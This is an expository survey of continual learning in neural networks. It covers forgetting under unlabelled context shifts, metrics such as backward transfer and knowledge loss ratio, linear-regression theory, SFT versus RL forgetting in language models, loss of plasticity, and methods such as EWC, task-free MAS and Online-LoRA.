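# Continual learning under unlabelled context shifts: forgetting, specialisation and change detection

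## Learning from a stream whose contexts are not labelled

Continual learning is the study of machine learning models that keep learning as the source of their data changes. For example, customers might type "swimsuit" into a shop's search box in June and "coat" in November. The model has to learn the new conditions and still work when the old ones return. When a neural network trains on something new, however, it tends to lose quickly and drastically what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Many real streams are harder still because the data contain no labels showing when a change has happened.

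A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures the network's error on an example as a single number. In classification, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Training consists of many gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them all slightly in those directions. Pretraining is the same procedure on an earlier, usually larger dataset, before the main training begins. Engineers then continue training from the resulting parameters, or freeze some of them.

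Ordinary training assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that this assumption fails when a long run of examples from one source is followed by a long run from another.

### Contexts and how they change

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, call such a source a context: an underlying distribution from which observations come. Most papers say "task", a word that van de Ven and colleagues avoid here because the literature uses it in several senses. The context set is the collection of these distributions, written $D_c$ for context $c$. The data stream is what the learner actually receives, a sequence of "experiences" $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, each containing one or more observations. The learner has free access to the current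 experience and to no other. One formula connects the two:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c} p_c^{t,i}\, D_c$$

Observation $i$ of experience $t$ comes from context $c$ with probability $p_c^{t,i}$. The set of contexts determines what can change, and the probabilities describe how it changes over time.

The kind of shift then depends on how the weights change over time. In a sudden shift, one context's weight drops from 1 to 0 between two experiences while another's jumps from 0 to 1, and that moment is a context boundary. In a gradual shift, the weights change over a longer period, so there is no context boundary. A context recurs when its weight rises again after a period at zero. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* contains a stream with both gradual and recurring shifts, with five contexts and 10,000 experiences of 128 images each. For the first 500 experiences, every image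 comes from context 1. Over the next 1,000, its weight falls linearly to zero while that of context 2 rises to 1, so at experience 1,000 about half the images come from each. The later contexts follow in the same way, and context 1 returns at the end.

Koh, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior*, built recurring streams after looking at years of search interest in swimsuits, coats and Christmas gifts. The frequency of each class follows a bell curve over time, the curves of different classes overlap, and the cycle repeats five times. Researchers call streams with such overlaps "blurry". The set of contexts can also be uncountable. If the stream consists of digits rotated by an arbitrary angle, every angle is a context and the sum in the formula becomes an integral.

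### Two kinds of missing information

The literature often conflates not knowing the context boundaries during training with not knowing which context applies at test time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) lists four meanings of "task agnostic": the learner does not know the context during testing, it does not know the context during training, it gets no notice of context switches, or there is no discrete set of contexts.

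In much of the research on class-incremental learning, where new contexts bring new classes, the learner is given context identities during training but not at test time. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, describes the standard version as one in which the learner is given each class's context during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction, and reserves "task-free" for learning in which the identities are missing from both training and testing. Many methods depend on having context identities during training. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018) objected that existing methods needed a signal when the context changed so that they could take some essential action, such as changing the loss function.

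Class labels often reveal the context even when no context label is provided. A learner that has seen only images labelled "0" and "1" can detect something new without a statistical test when an image labelled "2" arrives. Even in the gradual stream just described, context labels were available during training in the task- and class-incremental versions, but not in the domain-incremental one. A good class-incremental score is therefore weak evidence that a method would cope with an unannounced change.

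Koh and colleagues observe that "task-free" usually means only that the method is not allowed to use task boundaries; the stream still has them, and its distribution still shifts only at those boundaries.

### Three settings, and one image of a "2"

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the preprint that popularised the three standard settings, assumed clear boundaries during training and held that the settings no longer apply without them. The 2022 article dropped that restriction by defining each setting through the mapping the learner must learn. Here $X$ denotes the inputs, $C$ the contexts and $Y$ the labels within a context.

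The standard toy problem is Split MNIST. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Split MNIST divides them into five contexts of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). Suppose a model has finished training on all five contexts and the test image shows a "2".

| Setting | Mapping | Information at test time | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
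| Task-incremental | $X \times C \to Y$ | the image and its context | Is it a 2 or a 3? | 2 |
| Domain-incremental | $X \to Y$ | the image only | Is it even or odd? | even |
| Class-incremental | $X \to C \times Y$ | the image only | Which of the ten digits is it? | 2 |

The images and the stream are the same in every row. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two settings and a tenth of the time in the last. When van de Ven and colleagues trained a network on the five contexts in turn with no protection against forgetting, its final accuracy was about 84%, 60% and 20% in the three settings.

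In task-incremental learning, the context is known, so it can be used to select a separate set of output units or a separate network. Separate networks eliminate forgetting, so avoiding forgetting is not a sufficient goal. The harder problem is to share what the contexts have in common and do better than a collection of small independent networks.

In domain-incremental learning, every context has the same possible outputs. Driving in different weather is a natural example. The learner does not have to identify the current context, but it can use context-specific parts of a network only if it does. Split MNIST is a slightly odd example, because "0" and "2" belong to the same class, even digits.

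Class-incremental learning requires the learner to infer the context, at least implicitly, because identifying a digit also identifies the pair it came from. This is difficult because the learner must distinguish between classes it never saw together in training. In Adel's example, a learner trains on "1" and "2" first and on "7" and "8" later, but must still tell a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 7. Identifying the context is itself a class-incremental problem, with the mapping $X \to C$, so a separate module that guesses the context has the same difficulty.

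Real problems can mix the settings. If the digits and their rotation both change during the stream, the learner might have to name all ten digits (class-incremental) while ignoring the angle (domain-incremental).

### Measuring what was learned and lost

The usual measures come from a table of accuracies. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on test data from context $j$ just after training on context $i$. Here is an invented case with three contexts:

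| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on context 1 | 95% | | |
| After training on context 2 | 80% | 90% | |
| After training on context 3 | 60% | 70% | 92% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_{T,j}$ for $T$ contexts, which here comes to 74%. Backward transfer, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it, compares the last row with the diagonal:

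$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

Context 1 fell from 95% to 60%, a loss of 35 points, and context 2 lost 20 points, so backward transfer, the average change, is −27.5 points. A positive value would mean that later learning had improved earlier skills.

Forgetting is nearly the same quantity with the sign reversed, but the starting point differs. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract the final accuracy from the best accuracy the network ever had on that context before the final stage of training:

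$$f_j = \max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}$$

In the table this gives 35 points for context 1, the same drop as before. The two measures differ when accuracy on a context improves before it falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first context is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% over four stages. The loss is 20 points by backward transfer and 30 by forgetting, which also counts the 10 points gained in the second stage and later lost.

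These measures are still used. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026), a paper on optimisers for online continual learning, reports average accuracy and forgetting along with two other measures. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal (about 92% in the invented table). Averaged anytime accuracy is the average, across all stages, of the mean accuracy on the contexts seen so far (about 85%).

### When there are no boundaries to measure from

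Such a table requires the stream to be divided into contexts, because each row is a moment when a context has just ended and each column is a test set for one context. In a laboratory stream, the experimenter knows the contexts even when they blend smoothly, and can still measure some form of forgetting by testing the network every few hundred steps and comparing its scores with the best so far. But smooth blending leaves no moment "just after learning context 2", so the diagonal of the table can't be filled in. A stream that nobody constructed also has no separate test set for each context, so the table has no columns either.

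Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, argue that a stream has no built-in contexts and that the way it is divided partly determines how much forgetting there will be. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path, and divided that path into 5, 10 or 50 segments while keeping total computation the same. The number of segments changed which parts of the path the first network retained, but the division also affected training. They cite a cleaner case by Filat and colleagues, who held the stream, model and computing budget fixed and still found that forgetting and backward transfer changed with the split. Boundaries can thus be necessary for measuring forgetting even when training does not need them, and a forgetting figure means little unless readers know how the stream was divided.

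The simplest option is to track overall accuracy instead of measuring forgetting. Koh and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of samples seen and report the area under the curve, plus the final accuracy. This approach favours a learner that is useful throughout, but it cannot distinguish forgetting old knowledge from failing to learn new knowledge.

For that they turn to information theory. Pick any two moments $t_1$ and $t_2$, and let $Y_{t_1}$ and $Y_{t_2}$ be the model's predictions at those moments for a random test example whose true label is $Y$. The mutual information $I(Y_{t_1}; Y)$ is the amount that the earlier prediction reveals about the true label. The Knowledge Loss Ratio is the share of this information that the later prediction no longer supplies:

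$$\text{KLR}(t_1,t_2) = \frac{I(Y_{t_1}; Y \mid Y_{t_2})}{I(Y_{t_1}; Y)}$$

A companion metric, the Knowledge Gain Ratio, is the newly acquired information, $I(Y_{t_2}; Y \mid Y_{t_1})$, divided by the information the model still had to learn at $t_1$.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of the digits 0 to 3. At $t_1$ the model answers "0" to every 0 and 1, and "2" to every 2 and 3, so it can only tell which pair a digit belongs to. At $t_2$ it answers "0" to every even digit and "3" to every odd one. Accuracy on each pair is 50% both times, so the ordinary measure of forgetting is zero. But the model has lost everything it knew at $t_1$ and can now only tell even digits from odd ones, so both ratios are 100%.

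The measure can also miss forgetting. If the later model called every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0, its predictions would carry exactly as much information as before, so the measured loss would be zero even though every previously correct answer would now be wrong. Although the measure works without context boundaries, it needs labelled test data that represent the whole stream.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, also remove the reference to past data. They reason that a learner which trains on its own predictions receives no new information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the update has destroyed information the learner had. The "propensity to forget" at time $t$ is the divergence between the learner's predictions before $k$ such simulated updates and its average predictions after them. They prove that exact Bayesian updating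 scores zero. Gradient descent scores above zero even when the data distribution never changes, and in a small class-incremental experiment the score jumped at the boundary between contexts. The score measures a tendency of the learning rule, on a scale that differs between problems, and an engineer could not use it to check whether a model has forgotten last winter's images.

### Stability and plasticity

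Stability is the ability to retain existing knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge. Measures that reduce forgetting often make new learning harder, a conflict that the field, following Grossberg (1982), calls the stability–plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy does not show whether a network lacks stability or plasticity. A network that scores 0% on the first of two contexts and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

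Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure "intransigence" alongside forgetting. Intransigence is the accuracy that a reference model trained on all the data so far reaches on a new context, minus the continual learner's accuracy on that context. Protecting old parameters more strongly lowers forgetting but raises intransigence.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an unprotected network on twenty contexts of rotated digits. More training on each context helped the network learn it but increased forgetting enough to lower average accuracy at the end. With one pass over each context's data, average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, they were 43% and −40 points. From these figures, we can infer that average accuracy just after learning each context rose from about 61% to 81%.

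Sanati and colleagues found that networks trained most efficiently at an intermediate propensity to forget, even on stationary data, so less forgetting is not always better. An approximate learner has to discard some of its current state to make room for better estimates, and how much it should discard depends on whether the context has changed. A learner that knows the context boundaries can train freely within a context and store or protect the result when the context ends. Without known boundaries, it must either use one compromise level of forgetting throughout the stream or detect the changes itself.

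## Why learning a new context erases an old one

Each gradient step depends only on the current batch, so nothing in the step protects what the network does on other data. This causes catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the paper researchers usually cite as the origin of the subject.

### Interference between gradients

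Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on an old context A and a new context B, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A step of size $\eta$ on B's data moves the parameters, or weights, from $w$ to $w - \eta g_B$. To first order, this changes the old loss by

$$L_A(w - \eta g_B) - L_A(w) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive and training on B also improves performance on A. If the inner product is negative, training on B worsens performance on A, which is called interference.

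A simple example has two weights and one training example per context. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. Context A has input (1, 0) and target 1. Context B has input (1, 1) and target 0. The weights (1, 0) solve A, but on B they predict 1 instead of 0. The gradient on B is the error times the input (1, 1), so training on B lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The prediction on B is now correct, but the prediction on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which raises A's loss from 0 to 0.125.

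The weights (1, −1) would have solved both contexts. Gradient descent stops at (0.5, −0.5) because that is the closest solution of B to where it started, and B's single example cannot distinguish between the two. Going back and forth between the contexts gradually closes the gap:

| Stage | Weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| After B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0 |
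| After A again | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.125 |
| After B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.031 | 0 |

Each further cycle divides the loss by four, and the weights approach (1, −1).

At (1, 0), A's loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no harm to A from the first small step on B. That step moves the weights to $(1-\eta, -\eta)$. The prediction on A is now slightly too low while the prediction on B is still too high, so the two gradients conflict and every later step on B raises A's loss. In this model, $g_A \cdot g_B$ equals the product of the two errors times $x_A \cdot x_B$, the overlap between the inputs. If the inputs did not overlap, training on one context would not change the predictions on the other.

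Now suppose that both contexts have the input (1, 0), but A's target is 1 and B's is −1. No weights can solve both. Training on B moves the first weight to −1 and raises A's loss to 2. Returning to A reverses this, but makes no lasting progress. The best compromise, a weight of 0, leaves a loss of 0.5 in each context. Using the second input as a context label, +1 in A and −1 in B, would solve the problem. The inputs become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the weights (0, 1) solve both contexts. Because the inputs no longer overlap, training on one context doesn't disturb the other.

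### What theory proves about linear models

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this process for any number of contexts. It assumes that each context has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many sets of weights fit it perfectly. It also assumes that at least one set of weights, $w^\star$, fits every context, which rules out the case of opposite targets. The learner trains on each context until the loss on that context reaches zero, with no access to the others. Forgetting is the average squared error on the contexts seen so far.

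Under these assumptions, training on a context moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. Geometrically, this is a projection:

$$w_t - w^\star = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^\star)$$

Here $P_t$ is the projection for the context at stage $t$. A projection never lengthens a vector, so training never moves the weights farther from the shared solution $w^\star$, but the learner can still forget almost everything. Evron and colleagues constructed a sequence in which neighbouring contexts are so similar that the weights barely move towards $w^\star$, while most of the early contexts are nearly at right angles to the last one. With the data and the shared solution scaled so that total forgetting equals 1, the forgetting on such sequences approaches 1 as they get longer.

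The order of the contexts therefore matters a great deal. In 2022 the best bound for a random order grew with the number of weights, which made it almost useless for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence by showing that fitting a whole context is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. They also proved the first bound for random orders in which no context ever returns. The bounds that do not depend on the number of weights are:

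| Order of the contexts | Worst-case forgetting after $k$ stages |
|---|---|
| Each context once, in the worst order | approaches 1 |
| A fixed cycle of $T \ge 3$ contexts | between $T^2/(24ek)$ and $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, once $k > T^2$ |
| Random, with repeats | at most of order $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, on average |
| Random, each of $T$ contexts once | at most of order $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$, on average |

So a random order is enough to make forgetting fade in a long sequence, even without repetition or any protective method. But the guarantee is weak, because the learner needs ten thousand times as many stages to make $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ ten times smaller. The true rate may be much better, since the best known lower bound is only $1/k$, a gap that *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) emphasises. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*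 (2025) proves that choosing the order greedily, with each context visited once, can fail catastrophically where random orders converge.

Contexts in a natural stream do not arrive in random order. Seasons, for example, come in a cycle, and the bounds for cyclic order are worse by a factor that grows with the square of the number of contexts. Slow drift makes neighbouring contexts similar, which is one of the two conditions for the worst case. The theory also assumes that the learner finishes each context before the next begins, which it cannot do in a blurry stream.

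### Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained language model, training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a new purpose. The old context is then everything the model could do before fine-tuning. A common measure of forgetting, used in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), is the average drop in accuracy on tasks other than the new one.

The two main methods for teaching a model a new task are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared them by teaching a language model with 3 billion parameters mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.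 Dozens of models, trained with different settings, were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models had lost a substantial part. The difference was largest in mathematics, and a similar experiment with a simulated robot arm gave the same pattern.

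Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's output probabilities. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. They took $p$ to be the old model's probabilities and $q$ the new model's, on inputs from the new task. A curve based on this number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models.

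For a cleaner test, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The divergence now accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for the size of the weight changes, depending on how they measured it.

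A made-up example shows why RL tends to stay closer to the old distribution. Suppose the network is shown a 4, any even answer counts as correct, and the network gives 60% probability to "4", 19% to "8", 1% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. RL can reach perfect accuracy by removing the odd answers and scaling up the rest, to about 75%, 24% and 1%. SFT with the label "0" for every even digit would also reach perfect accuracy, but by moving all the probability to an answer that started at 1%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old, $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$, is 0.22 for RL and 4.6 for SFT.

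Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully correct solution with the smallest such divergence. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL from their forgetting curve, although in the digit experiment that direction predicted forgetting almost as well (93%). They also calculated the labels that would minimise divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On this account, RL reduces forgetting only because it tends to find a nearby solution.

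In general, the divergence on new data does not determine how much a learner forgets. In the two-weight example, (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) give identical predictions on context B, so any measure of change on B is the same for both, even though one has forgotten half of A and the other nothing. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting in terms of a KL divergence, but that divergence is measured on the old context, where a learner may no longer have any data. The correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found must therefore depend on how real networks generalise, and they acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain it.

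Later measurements disagree about RL itself:

- In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), RL caused a negligible loss of the ability to follow instructions.
- A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also found very little forgetting under RL. However, two other models that had drifted equally far, by a different measure from KL, retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.
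- Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 cases of further training, mostly of widely used models. They counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after, with a correction for guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and SFT and RL behaved similarly.
- In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), models learned to imitate a teacher model, using either their own outputs or outputs from elsewhere. Using their own outputs did not reduce forgetting. The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, mattered far more.

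Harmon and colleagues compared models whose developers had used different data and amounts of training, so their result doesn't rule out an advantage for RL under equal conditions. The imitation experiments are a more direct challenge, because Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own outputs. But imitating a teacher differs from learning from a reward. It is safest to conclude that RL often causes little forgetting, and that the training setup can matter as much as the choice of method.

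Average scores can also hide forgetting during RL. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems during training and reports that the model loses the ability to solve some of them and does not regain it.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect SFT and RL to differ in how much they forget. In its analysis, a model divides its probability between an old behaviour and a new one. The optimum for SFT on new data alone gives the old behaviour zero probability. RL preserves the old behaviour almost perfectly if the two behaviours are very different, but this result assumes that RL's target explicitly includes the old behaviour. The RL runs of Shenfeld and colleagues had no explicit term for the old behaviour.

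Forgetting also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small language models mostly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model initially trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter could learn more Spanish without getting worse at English. A model trained on 17,000 per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In terms of the linear example, the first model had enough spare capacity for a joint solution, while the second had too little left to reach a good one.

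Marek and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but took proportionally more steps. The linear theory cannot explain this, because it predicts that training ends at the same point for any small enough learning rate.

### Erased or only harder to reach

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge needed to give the right one. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a chat model that refused every harmful request in a test. After ten training passes over ten unrelated examples designed to change its identity, it refused none. Ten examples seem far too few to erase the results of extensive safety training. The paper introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for lost performance that a little retraining on old examples can restore.

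Harmon and colleagues found simpler cases when they read the models' answers. Some models trained on code wrapped their answers in a program, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter. The scoring counted these answers as lost knowledge, although only the format had changed.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed how hidden knowledge can return without retraining on old data. They trained a small language model on invented biographies with facts such as hometowns and employers. They split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half.

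Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although the data contained nothing about group A, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A's facts declined at a steady rate instead.

The collapse is a form of the interference described above. Questions about hometowns are similar, so their internal representations overlap, and a gradient step on one also changes the model's outputs for the others. Early in training on B, every new example shifts probability towards B's half of the answers. These shifts add up until the model gives answers from B's half to all of A's questions too. If it had to choose within A's half, it would still answer most of A's questions correctly.

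The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. A large shift shared across facts therefore shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

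Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. When the model was fine-tuned on invented people with randomly assigned facts, its old knowledge collapsed and then partly returned. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, the old knowledge never returned. They suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training does not undo it. In both cases, removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts but lost some of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

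This is strong evidence that much of the measured loss was not erasure, though it comes from one pretrained model and one type of knowledge. So a test soon after a context shift may greatly overstate the permanent damage.

### When a network can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, whether or not it retains what it learned before. The linear model above does not lose plasticity, since it fits each new context perfectly no matter how many came before.

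Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network gets worse at learning as it moves through many contexts. Each context was a pair of image classes, such as cats and houses. The network learned to distinguish the two classes from 1,200 training images, then moved on to a new pair. The pairs did not get harder over time, so falling accuracy on new pairs meant the network was getting worse at learning. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every step size shown.

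In that experiment the researchers reset the output layer at each change, which gave the network information about the boundaries. In another experiment they gave it no such information, and each context used a different rearrangement of the pixels in the MNIST digits. Accuracy rose over the first contexts and then fell steadily.

A further experiment separated the problem from forgetting by continuing to train the network on all the old image classes as it learned new ones. It learned 100 classes, five at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

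Many units in these networks had become dormant, or almost always inactive, and others had become too similar to one another. Dohare and colleagues maintained plasticity by regularly resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

Language models show the effect too, though it is smaller. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. Larger models improved at first, but all of them eventually got slower. The decline began after about

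$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

language periods, where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they tested.

Dormant units do not fully explain the decline. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Weight size and attention patterns did not change consistently with the decline either.

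Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model's learning speed fell below its initial level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Since this loss occurred without any changes of context, a learner that detected every change could still lose its ability to learn.

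## Protecting old knowledge without knowing when the context changes

Methods for reducing forgetting restrict changes to the parameters, replay old examples, freeze most of the network, or store knowledge outside the weights. Many originally saved something at each context boundary, so when the boundaries are unknown they need another signal for when to save, or a way to save continuously.

### Penalising changes to important parameters

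Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier contexts. Suppose a network has finished learning context A, with parameters $\theta^A$, and is now learning context B. EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^A)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The second pulls each parameter back towards its old value, like a spring with stiffness $F_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the pull. $F_i$ is the average, over A's examples, of the squared derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to parameter $i$. If $F_i$ is large, a small change in that parameter would noticeably alter the network's predictions on A. The learner stores two extra numbers per parameter, $F_i$ and $\theta_i^A$, but none of A's data.

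In the earlier two-weight example, context A had the input (1, 0) and context B the input (1, 1). With squared error, a weight's importance is its average squared input, so in context A the first weight has importance 1 and the second has importance 0. EWC therefore penalises changes to the first weight but not the second. Training on B then ends at (1, −1), which solves both contexts, instead of at (0.5, −0.5).

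EWC does worse if the contexts come in the opposite order. Suppose the learner starts with B and has weights (0, 0), which solve it. B's prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. But EWC stores a separate importance for each weight, here 1 for both, so it penalises this change anyway. With $\lambda = 1$, training on A ends at (0.5, 0), which predicts 0.5 in both contexts, though the target is 1 in A and 0 in B.

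The values $F_i$ are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, whose other entries measure how pairs of parameters act together. Using the full matrix would solve this problem, but for a vision network with 86.6 million parameters it would have about 7.5 quadrillion entries. EWC uses only the diagonal, so it works best when different contexts rely on different parameters, which depends on how far the network's units have specialised.

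EWC needs to know when context A ends because $\theta^A$ has to be a good solution for A. The learner must record $\theta^A$ after learning A but before training on B changes the parameters, and must calculate $F_i$ while A's data are still available. Synaptic Intelligence, a related method, updates its importance values throughout training, but it still needs to know when a context ends because it changes the penalty only then.

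### Updating the penalty when the loss levels off

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, used the training loss instead of task boundaries to decide when to protect what a network has learned. A falling loss means the network is still learning, and a rising loss means the new examples are harder or different. They reasoned that a good time to protect its knowledge is when the loss is low and steady.

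They built on Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which uses the same kind of penalty as EWC but a different measure of importance:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial F(x_k)}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|$$

Here $F(x_k)$ is the network's output for example $x_k$, so $\Omega_i$ measures how sensitive the output is to parameter $i$. As *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) explains, this calculation does not use the loss, so it works on unlabelled data.

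The task-free version works as follows:

1. The learner takes a few gradient steps on the newest examples and on a small buffer of old ones, with the importance penalty added to the loss. The buffer holds up to 100 examples. After each step, it keeps whichever old and new examples have the highest loss.
2. The learner tracks its most recent losses in a sliding window. When their mean and variance both fall below set thresholds, it recalculates the importance values on the buffer and records the current parameters as the new reference point.
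3. It makes no further update until the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above the mean of that plateau.

For example, if the losses on a plateau have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean loss must rise above 0.12 before the learner starts looking for another plateau. The learner averages each new set of importance values with the old ones, because adding them up, as the original MAS did, would make the penalty grow until training became unstable.

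Aljundi and colleagues tested the method by training a network to recognise actors' faces from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, in order. An annotator indicated only whether two sequences of face images showed the same person. Without the importance penalty, accuracy rose by 20% at first, then declined after the third episode. With the penalty, it kept rising and finally matched the accuracy of a network trained once on the same data in shuffled order. A network that went through the shuffled data many times did only 8% better. The method also reduced forgetting in a simulated drone that flew through four different corridors.

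Part of the improvement came from the buffer, since it raised accuracy with or without the penalty. But mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so they could fill many of the buffer's 100 places.

The penalty sometimes slowed learning, especially when the new data were much more informative than the old. Aljundi and colleagues conclude that whether the added stability is worthwhile depends on how quickly the data change.

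### Freezing one adapter and starting another

Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024), in *Online-LoRA*, use plateaus to decide when to add new parameters. Their method is based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4. A typical matrix in a medium-sized vision network has 768 × 768, or 589,824, entries, while the two matrices of a rank-4 adapter have 6,144 in total. Online-LoRA adds adapters to 24 such matrices, for a total of about 147,000 trainable parameters in a network of 86.6 million.

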